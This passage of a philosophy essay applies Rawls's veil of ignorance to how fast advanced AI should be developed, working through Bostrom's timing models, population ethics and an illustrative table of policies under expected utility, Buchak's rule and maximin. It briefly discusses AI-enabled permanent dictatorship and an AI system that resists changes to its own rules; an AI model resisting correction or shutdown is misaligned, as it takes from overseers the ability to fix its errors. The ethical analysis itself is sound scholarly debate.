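Possible people would choose the larger population, although everyone in it is much worse off. Parties who know they will exist would compare 60 with 20 and choose the smaller population.

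Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the parties should not assume they will exist whatever they choose, because that is like assuming they will be men when choosing a principle that disadvantages women. He also argued that it makes no sense for people to suppose that, in the actual history of the world, they might never exist. He concluded that this kind of contract cannot settle how many people there should be.

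The comparison with men and women is less convincing if never being born is no loss to anyone. A woman whom a principle disadvantages has a complaint, but a couple who decide not to have a child make nobody worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Jan Narveson, who held that morality favours "making people happy" and is neutral about "making happy people". On this view the parties may assume that they exist.

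Mogensen reaches a similar result with a different argument. Parties who worried about whether they would be born might want earlier generations to have acted exactly as they did, however unjustly, because otherwise the parties would not exist. But the parties are already certain that they exist, and no choice of principle can give them evidence either way. They can therefore set that worry aside and compare the principles by how well people live under them.

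This seems the best assumption for a designer to make, but if the candidates include principles about population size, the parties will tend to favour a small number of well-off people. The designer should leave those principles out and ask only what generations owe to whoever exists.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Parfit asks whether this would be bad and whether these people would have acted wrongly. Parties who consider only existing people may find nothing to object to, because nobody in the example has a shorter or poorer life than they could have had.

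The philosopher Johan Gustafsson raised a related problem, which Mogensen discusses. Suppose one candidate principle tells every generation to consume everything and leave no descendants. If the parties can make every generation follow it, they must be the first generation, since no later one could exist, and they may well choose it. Mogensen replies that the parties' choice is only evidence about which history they live in and does not create one. They therefore have a reason to reject the principle, since they would rather learn that they may belong to a rich later generation than that they are the only generation and a poor one. People who knew that they lived today would not have this reason.

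### People alive now and the pace of AI

Whether the parties know their generation matters most when a new technology could bring large benefits soon but might do permanent damage. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers how soon to develop AI far more capable than people if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares developing it to having dangerous surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die and advanced AI might find ways to prevent those deaths.

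In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once with a risk x of killing everybody gives them an expected 1,400(1 − x) years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below about 33%.

Waiting may make AI safer. In his next model, Bostrom assumes that about 2.5% of people die in each year of delay, while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under his formula is after a little over nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of waiting would then cut the risk by only about two percentage points, too little to make up for the deaths that year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best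 delay is about eight months.

Most of the added life in these calculations comes from assuming that AI will cure ageing and that people everywhere will get the cure. Bostrom's other models add features such as risk aversion, which usually lengthens the delay. He also expects research to be most productive once developers can test the finished system, so he favours moving quickly until it exists and then being ready to pause briefly before using it widely.

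People alive now have different interests. Bostrom points out that the old, ill and poor have less to lose and often cannot wait, so giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the delay further. This depends on who counts as worst-off. Someone who considers about seventy years a full life would give more weight to young people, who could lose most of their lives in a catastrophe. Bostrom rejects this view because AI might restore old people's health as well as lengthen their lives.

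Comparing two policies shows how hiding the parties' generation changes the choice. Under the fast policy, there is a 90% chance that everyone in every generation lives at level 100, and a 10% chance that a small group takes permanent control and everyone else lives at level 10. The slow policy removes this danger, but the medical advances come too late for people alive now, who live at level 60, while later generations live at level 100.

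| Whose interests the parties consider | Fast policy | Slow policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, knowing that they live now | 91 | 60 | Fast |
| Their own, their children's and their grandchildren's, equally | 91 | 86.7 | Fast |
| Their own, with an equal chance of being in any of ten generations | 91 | 96 | Slow |

The people who wait bear nearly all the harm of a delay, but every later generation would have to live with a permanent dictatorship. The second row shows the weakness of Rawls's first repair, because on these figures the parties would choose the slow policy only if they cared about their great-great-grandchildren as much as themselves. Parties who use maximin would choose it even if they knew they lived now, since the worst level is 60 under the slow policy and 10 under the fast one.

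Rawls's second repair leads to the same choice as the third row. A party could ask whether they would want people in an earlier century to have taken a 10% risk of permanent dictatorship to get a medicine sooner. If that medicine had arrived thirty years later, the party would probably be no worse off today. This reasoning supports waiting only while the wait reduces the danger, because later people gain nothing from further delay.

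Some philosophers would object to giving every generation the same weight. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future have rights now, but that these are less stringent than the rights of people already alive, other things being equal. Even if each later generation counted half as much as the present one, the slow policy would still score 92.7 against 91.

The result is different if the 10% risk is extinction, so that no later generation exists. People alive now can expect 90 from the fast policy and 60 from the slow one, and any later people who exist will live at 100 under either. If never being born is not a loss, no generation does better under the slow policy, so hiding which generation the parties belong to gives them no reason to choose it.

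The parties therefore need a separate reason to protect humanity from extinction. The just savings principle provides one if they accept Rawls's view of society as cooperation that continues from one generation to the next. People who take a large risk of ending their society fail to preserve its just institutions, as they would if they let its courts collapse. This duty does not require them to have more children or populate other planets.

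The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other reasons to avoid extinction. Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our projects would lose their value for us if we expected nobody to come after us. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating a means of extinction makes people less secure even if no extinction follows. Both reasons appeal to the interests of people who exist, so parties who assume they exist can accept them. They would also weaken the case for speed in Bostrom's calculation, since life would be worth less to people who expected no successors or lived under such a threat.

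In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and paying little attention to what people want. He thinks an ordinary person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He also proposes requiring developers to get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Bostrom says that he left the interests of possible future people for later work, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

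Requiring consent would prevent a few companies from taking the risk on everyone else's behalf, but it would not be enough to protect people born later. Only people alive now could vote, and a majority of them might accept a risk of permanent dictatorship in return for longer lives. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

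A designer should therefore hide from the parties which generation they belong to when they choose general principles. Legislators will know which year it is, and they need to, because they cannot set a sensible length for a delay without knowing how many people are ill and how quickly safety research is advancing. The savings principle would then limit the permanent risks that legislators may take to benefit people who can vote for them.

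### Principles that later people can change

Later generations might also inherit our moral mistakes. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be making similar errors.

Rawls's second repair helps explain why the parties would take this warning seriously. Suppose people in England in 1850 had built software to decide court cases and made it impossible to change. Married women then generally could not own property in their own names, so the software would still give wives' earnings to their husbands today. No party who might live today would want earlier generations to have done this. Since the parties do not know their generation, they also cannot assume that it is the first to get morality right.

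The parties would have good reason to choose a principle of revisability, under which each generation may change the rules it inherits for AI and must leave the next generation able to do the same. This resembles the just savings principle, except that people pass on the ability to correct mistakes instead of wealth. Revisability would rule out a system that resists changes to its own rules, even if nearly everyone now alive approves of those rules.

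Revision can also make rules worse. A government might remove a ban on using AI to track its opponents and call this moral progress. People need some stability, because they cannot plan their lives around protections that may disappear next year. And Rawls's parties are supposed to agree once and for all.

These are reasons to make some rules harder to change than others. The parties could permanently protect the liberties people need to discover and correct errors, such as free speech, the vote, and the power to alter or switch off an AI system. They could leave most other rules open to revision, including how an assistant should discuss religion or what it may do for a child. Their agreement would still be final, because the principle that rules can be revised would not change.

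We may also be wrong about which liberties to protect. But anyone who wanted to show that we had chosen badly would need to be able to speak, organise and change the rules, so these liberties are the safest to make permanent.

The parties would also need to decide who may make revisions. If a developer could rewrite the rules for its own system whenever it liked, the principle would protect the developer's freedom more than anyone else's. Important changes could require publicly stated reasons and two votes with an election between them. An AI system that millions of people consult every day could influence those votes, so voters should be able to get advice from other sources.

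## One choice worked through under different veils

An invented example makes it easier to compare these decisions about what to hide. Suppose 10% of people in a society develop AI, 60% use it, and 30% have lost their jobs to it. The parties must choose one of three policies. The numbers stand for how well people's lives go and are only illustrative.

| | Developers (10%) | Users (60%) | Displaced workers (30%) |
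|---|---|---|---|
| Fast release | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Shared gains | 70 | 65 | 45 |
| Delay | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Fast release lets developers sell each new system as soon as it works. Shared gains allows the same systems but taxes developers and users to support displaced workers. This option comes closest to Gabriel's suggestion that AI should benefit the least well-off most. Delay bars anyone from releasing a more capable system until outsiders have tested it.

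A catastrophe would leave everyone at 0. It is equally likely under Fast release and Shared gains, and cannot happen under Delay.

Every group does better under Shared gains than under Delay, so the parties have no reason to choose Delay unless they know about the catastrophe.

### Roles known, then hidden

If the parties know their roles but have not heard of the catastrophe, developers and users want Fast release and displaced workers want Shared gains. Fast release would win a vote by 70% to 30%. But Rawls's parties must be unanimous, and they reach no agreement because a displaced worker's representative has no reason to accept 20 when another policy offers 45.

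Now suppose the designer hides the roles but reveals the size of each group, and the parties have an equal chance of being anyone. The expected utilities are:

- Fast release: 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 64
- Shared gains: 0.1 × 70 + 0.6 × 65 + 0.3 × 45 = 59.5
- Delay: 0.1 × 50 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47

Parties who maximise expected utility choose Fast release. Parties who use maximin compare the displaced workers' levels (20, 45 and 40) and choose Shared gains.

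For Buchak's rule, the parties need the chance of reaching each level. Under Fast release, everyone gets at least 20, the chance of getting 60 more is 0.7, and the chance of getting another 20 on top of that is 0.1. With r(p) = p², the values are:

- Fast release: 20 + 0.7² × 60 + 0.1² × 20 = 49.6
- Shared gains: 45 + 0.7² × 20 + 0.1² × 5 = 54.85
- Delay: 40 + 0.7² × 10 = 44.9

These parties also choose Shared gains, and they do not have to be as cautious as this to do so. If r(p) is p raised to some power, they switch from Fast release to Shared gains when the power reaches about 1.4. (A power of 1 gives ordinary expected utility.)

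### A catastrophe at unknown odds

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Suppose the designer agrees and tells the parties only that a catastrophe is possible under Fast release and Shared gains.

Maximin is the only one of the three rules that works without a probability. The worst outcomes are now 0, 0 and 40, so the parties choose Delay. They would choose it even if the true chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, although Delay would then almost certainly leave every group worse off than Shared gains.

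### A catastrophe at known odds

If the parties know that the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected utility of Fast release is 64(1 − p). This equals Delay's 47 when:

p = 1 − 47/64 ≈ 26.6%

Below that figure the parties choose Fast release, and above it they choose Delay. They never choose Shared gains, because it carries the same risk as Fast release and has a lower average.

Bostrom's limit of about 97% comes from the same formula. It is much higher because in his simplest model superintelligence multiplies people's remaining years by 35, while in this example Fast release is only about a third better than Delay.

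Under Buchak's rule, the chance of reaching each level above 0 is multiplied by 1 − p and then squared, so the value of Shared gains becomes 54.85(1 − p)². That value equals Delay's 44.9 when p is about 9.5%. The parties choose Shared gains if p is lower than that and Delay if it is higher.

Buchak's original argument deals with policies whose results are certain, so using the rule for a possible catastrophe goes beyond it. The parties are now uncertain about both who they are and what will happen to the world. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) describes three ways to combine these uncertainties. The parties can work out how good each person's prospects are and then compare people. They can work out how good each possible future is for society and then compare futures. Or they can treat "being a user when all goes well" and "being a user in a catastrophe"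 as separate outcomes of a single lottery, which is how the 9.5% figure was calculated.

All three methods give 9.5% here because the catastrophe leaves everyone at 0 and the risk function is a simple power. The methods give different results if the catastrophe is instead a seizure of power in which developers stay at 100 and everyone else falls to 0. If its probability is 10%, the single lottery gives Shared gains a value of 45.5, which beats Delay, while the other two methods give it about 44.6, which is not enough to beat Delay.

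Nebel thinks that parties behind a veil would have to use the single lottery. He shows that this method sometimes favours a policy that gives every individual worse prospects, and sometimes one that produces a worse distribution whatever happens. He thinks this undermines Buchak's argument. A designer can still use the rule, but should check whether the three methods agree and report any disagreement.

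Knowing the odds would not help parties who also knew their roles. If they maximised expected utility, developers would prefer Fast release to Delay up to a risk of 50%, and users up to 37.5%. Displaced workers would prefer Shared gains to Delay only up to about 11%. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) expects the opposite, that poor people are more willing to gamble because extra income is worth more to them. The displaced workers here are cautious because Shared gains puts them only 5 units above Delay.

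### Hiding the generation

Suppose the parties do not know whether they belong to the present generation or to one of nine later ones of the same size, and have an equal chance of being in each of the ten. Under all three policies, everyone in the later generations is at 80, or at 0 if a catastrophe has already happened. If the catastrophe is extinction, this calculation assumes that people who never exist count as 0.

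The expected utilities are now:

- Fast release: (1 − p)(64 + 9 × 80)/10 = 78.4(1 − p)
- Delay: (47 + 9 × 80)/10 = 76.7

The parties switch from Fast release to Delay when p is about 2.2%, compared with 26.6% before. Shared gains remains slightly below Fast release, at 77.95(1 − p).

With no risk of catastrophe, Buchak's rule scores Fast release at 76.5, Shared gains at 76.1 and Delay at 73.7, so the parties who chose Shared gains when they knew their generation now choose Fast release. Displaced workers were 30% of the people a party might be, but they are 3% once later generations are included, so the rule gives their losses less weight. Hiding the generation to protect later people may therefore weaken the protection of the worst-off people alive now. The parties switch to Delay when the risk of catastrophe reaches about 1.8%.

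If the catastrophe is extinction and never existing is not a loss, the limit for expected utility goes back to 26.6%. If later people survive the catastrophe and live at 0, the limit is 2.2% whether or not never existing is a loss.

### The results together

| What the parties know | Expected utility | Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their roles, but nothing about a catastrophe | No agreement | No agreement | No agreement |
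| The size of each group, but not their roles | Fast release | Shared gains | Shared gains |
| Also that a catastrophe is possible | Cannot be applied | Cannot be applied | Delay |
| Also the odds of catastrophe | Fast release below 26.6%, then Delay | Shared gains below 9.5%, then Delay | Delay |
| The same, but not their generation | Fast release below 2.2%, then Delay | Fast release below 1.8%, then Delay | Delay |

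The limits matter more because estimates of the risk fall on both sides of them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives further results from the 2023 survey of AI researchers described earlier. Among 1,321 of them, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

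At 5%, parties who know their generation choose Fast release if they maximise expected utility, but Shared gains if they follow Buchak's rule. Parties who do not know their generation choose Delay under either rule. At 16.2%, among parties with known odds, only those who know their generation and maximise expected utility still choose Fast release.

Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, which a designer might consult for a firmer estimate. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is probably not independent evidence, since the models have learned from published human estimates. It also would not settle the choice under Buchak's rule, because the typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. The parties could end up with Shared gains or Delay depending on whether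 the designer consulted cheap or expensive models.

### Changing the assumptions

In the example, Delay is perfectly safe, which is unrealistic. Besides the danger that careless developers take the lead, Bostrom mentions that a pause could push work into secret military programmes. Computer hardware might also keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance dangerously fast afterwards.

If a catastrophe is possible under Delay too, the worst outcome is 0 under all three policies, so they tie under maximin. Rawls's refinement of maximin, usually called leximin, breaks ties by comparing the next-worst positions. These are 20, 45 and 40, so the parties choose Shared gains. A one-in-a-billion risk under Delay is enough to change their choice, even if the risk under Shared gains is one in ten. When the odds are unknown, maximin therefore supports Delay only if the designer has declared it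 completely safe.

The other rules respond more gradually. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026. Their median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts are not estimates of what a particular policy would do, and the catastrophe is milder than the one in the example, but they are useful for a test. Suppose the risk is 2% under Delay and 10% under the other two policies:

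| | Limit if Delay is safe | Limit if Delay carries a 2% risk | Choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 26.6% | 28.0% | Fast release both times |
| Buchak's rule | 9.5% | 11.3% | Delay, then Shared gains |
| Expected utility, generation hidden | 2.2% | 4.1% | Delay both times |

Only Buchak's rule gives a different choice, because 10% lies between its two limits.

Shared gains may also work less well than the first table assumes, and even a small failure in the welfare system could move cautious parties toward either Delay or Fast release, depending on their decision rule. Suppose the support for displaced workers is badly run and they end up at 35 instead of 45. They would then be worse off than under Delay, so parties who use maximin would choose Delay even if they hadn't been told about a possible catastrophe. Under Buchak's rule, Shared gains would still beat Fast release,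 but only by 49.75 to 49.6. If displaced workers were at 34, Fast release would win.

The designer also had to decide how bad a catastrophe is. If it counts as −100 instead of 0, the expected-utility limit for parties who know their generation falls from 26.6% to 10.4%. The limit depends on how much people gain from AI compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe.

Jones reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Both figures are illustrative, and he too counts death as 0. If the value of income grows with its logarithm, people should accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times richer. In two other standard models, where extra income loses its value faster, they should stop using the AI when the total risk reaches about 4% or 2%. Anyone who draws up a table like the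 first one here makes the same kind of judgment when deciding how far above 50 to put a user under Fast release.

### Which stipulation mattered most

For parties who calculate with probabilities, hiding the generation has the largest effect. It divides the expected-utility limit by about twelve, while replacing expected utility with Buchak's rule divides it by less than three. The effect depends on how many later generations the designer includes. With n of them, the limit is 17/(64 + 80n):

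| Later generations | Limit for Fast release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% |
| 1 | 11.8% |
| 9 | 2.2% |
| 99 | 0.2% |

Nothing in the example justifies assuming nine later generations. The limit also depends on the assumption that Delay leaves later people no worse off. If Delay left them at 78 instead of 80, the limit with nine later generations would roughly double, to 4.5%.

Mentioning a catastrophe is decisive for parties who use maximin, because it moves them from Shared gains to Delay whatever the catastrophe's probability. Hiding people's roles made agreement possible, but the parties could agree on any of the three policies, depending on the other stipulations and the decision rule.

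A designer who had already settled on a policy could therefore find a veil to produce it, and give a respectable reason:

| Wanted result | What to tell the parties | Decision rule | Reason to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast release | Group sizes, and nothing about a catastrophe | Expected utility | Nobody has reliable odds of a catastrophe |
| Shared gains | No group sizes, and nothing about a catastrophe | Maximin | Principles should not depend on one society's class sizes |
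| Delay | A catastrophe is possible, but not how likely | Maximin | Nobody has reliable odds of a catastrophe |

The first and last designers give the same reason for opposite results. It is a good reason not to give the parties a precise figure, but it does not explain why one designer left out the catastrophe or why the other gave no range of estimates.

A reader who suspects that a veil was chosen for its result can change one stipulation at a time and recalculate. This requires only the levels and the group sizes, so a designer who refuses to publish them gives grounds for suspicion. If a single change reverses the choice, the reader should check whether the designer applies the reason for that stipulation consistently. For example, a designer who withholds the odds of catastrophe because they are speculative should not tell the parties that exactly 30% of people will lose their jobs,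 since that is also a forecast.

If a designer uses Buchak's rule and puts the risk at 10%, the rule selects Delay, but the estimate is only half a percentage point from the limit, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. At 1% or 40%, a fairly large error in the estimate would not change the result, though a change in who counts or in how bad a catastrophe is might.
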